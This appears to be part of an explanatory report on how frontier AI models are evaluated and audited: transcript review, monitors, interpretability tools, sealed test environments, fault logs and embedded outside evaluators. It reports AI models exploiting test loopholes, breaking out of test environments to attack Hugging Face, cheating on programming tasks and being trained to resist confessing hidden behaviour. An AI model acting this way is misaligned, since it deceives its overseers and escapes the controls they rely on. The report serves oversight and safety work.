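The set of known wrong answers is harder to write, because a model that looks for loopholes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, may find a wrong answer that passes and that no tester had thought of. Testers can add each loophole to the set, but only after finding it by reading what the model did.

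### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a test run, including the model's actions and often its written reasoning. It can show that a model passed by copying an answer, or failed because a tool was broken.

The main obstacle to reading transcripts by hand is their volume. When Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for break-ins, a person reading one every five minutes would have needed almost six working years. A random sample is enough for common faults, since finding no instance of a fault in 300 transcripts suggests that its rate is below about 1 percent. But random sampling is nearly useless for rare faults. Six of Anthropic's runs had led to break-ins, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them.

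Testers therefore use AI models to do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had six days on site in all to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

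AuditBench found a related problem. When the agent could read another program's test records, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents with the records questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and spent much of that questioning on ideas from the records. The crew at Three Mile Island likewise stopped looking for a leak once the lamp seemed to rule one out.

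AI readers also need positive controls. Testers can mix transcripts of known misconduct in with the others and count how many the readers flag. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says it has worked with METR to stress-test its monitors, the programs that watch its models for misbehaviour, and that the two have agreed in outline on a broader test.

### Looking inside the model

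Examining an AI model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, is the closest equivalent to adding a pressure sensor beside Texas City's displacer. The activations may still contain some information about the truth even if the model was trained to give misleading answers.

AuditBench tested five such tools. They raised the average detection rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which sorts activations into recognisable topics, raised detection of the bias against AI regulation from one of 16 audits to eight. Two of the tools that wrote varied prompts found the bias in 15.

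The auditing agent is responsible for some of the disappointing results. With the model that cheated on programming problems, the topic tool found features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better auditor might have used the clue. For now, internal examination is a useful second method on some models, but it has not proved reliable enough to trust as an engineer would trust a pressure sensor.

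### Saying where a score stops being valid

A better display at Texas City would have shown "9 feet or more" whenever liquid covered the transmitter. Similarly, an evaluation can report a score as a minimum once a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks.

Evaluators have started to state other limits. METR (2026) said it had used five tasks over ten business days to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research. It said it had not tried to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend, so readers can tell that the tests don't establish whether the model is honest.

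It is much harder to say how far a result extends beyond the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The range over which a result holds also needs regular revision. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, says in its full title that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

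### Checking the test environment and logging its faults

The misunderstanding over Irregular's test environments would have been easy to catch. Before a run, a tester can try to reach an outside computer from inside the environment by every available route, and every attempt should fail. The tester should also make the same attempts from a machine known to be online, where they should succeed, because a broken test would fail even in an environment that isn't sealed.

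Repeating the probe after the run would detect any setting that had changed since the first probe. The Health and Safety Executive similarly recommends testing a safety device before and after work on it. But a probe can find only routes that the tester thinks to try. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a software flaw that nobody knew about, so their environment would probably have passed the probe.

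A log of evaluation faults takes even less effort. It should include faults that staff fixed in minutes, since those were the entries missing at Buncefield, and warnings that somebody dismissed. Anthropic's reviewers rejected accurate warnings about training tasks as false alarms. If rejected warnings were logged, a second reviewer could sample them and see how often the first reviewer was wrong.

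Log entries need the supplier's name as well as a date, so that a fault found by one customer can alert the supplier's others. Irregular's environments affected four developers, which disclosed their incidents separately over about two months. Companies have a reason to keep such logs private, because a long list of faults can become evidence against them. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. But without a log, a company cannot tell how many incidents it has had.

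### Bringing in outsiders

Staff at Texas City signed for checks that nobody had done, and an AI developer's staff could do the same. Outside evaluators offer some protection, but they have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

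In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommended running such assessments continuously and publishing detailed reports at least every quarter.

Anthropic moved first, giving six employees of the outside evaluator METR company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors by mid-October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Other evaluators start with less access,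 and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

A separate METR project, which began before the pledge, shows what outside reviewers can find with this kind of access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also reviewed part of the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low but, unlike the company, found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

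But readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the speed estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement when it would normally want to see the evidence.

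OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it is to examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December |
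| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's task is the closest to a proof test because it will examine the evaluations themselves. Transluce discloses the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

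Critics said OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi welcomed the projects but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The auditors at Buncefield also didn't check whether the site followed its own safety rules.

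Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals may now volunteer less information.

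Nobody has settled who should pay evaluators. METR tested Opus 5.5 without payment, and Transluce is accepting only computing and workspace from OpenAI. That protects their independence, but charities can fund only a limited number of six-week visits. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

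### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should make such a case before they start training a frontier model (one of the most capable models).

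The timing fits the evidence that models can do harm long before release, but it makes the argument harder to support because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers would have to extrapolate from earlier models, which is risky when abilities change quickly, or rely on precautions such as isolation and monitoring. Precautions support the argument better because testers can check them before training starts, by probing a sealed environment and planting misconduct for a monitor to find.

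A safety case proves little on its own, since engineers at Texas City had ruled out overfilling because of instruments that nobody maintained. It would guard against that mistake if it listed, beside each claim, its supporting test, the date of the test's last positive control and the share of planted faults that the test caught.

Outsiders also need to read it. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety-case documents during its pilot, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include every model still in training.
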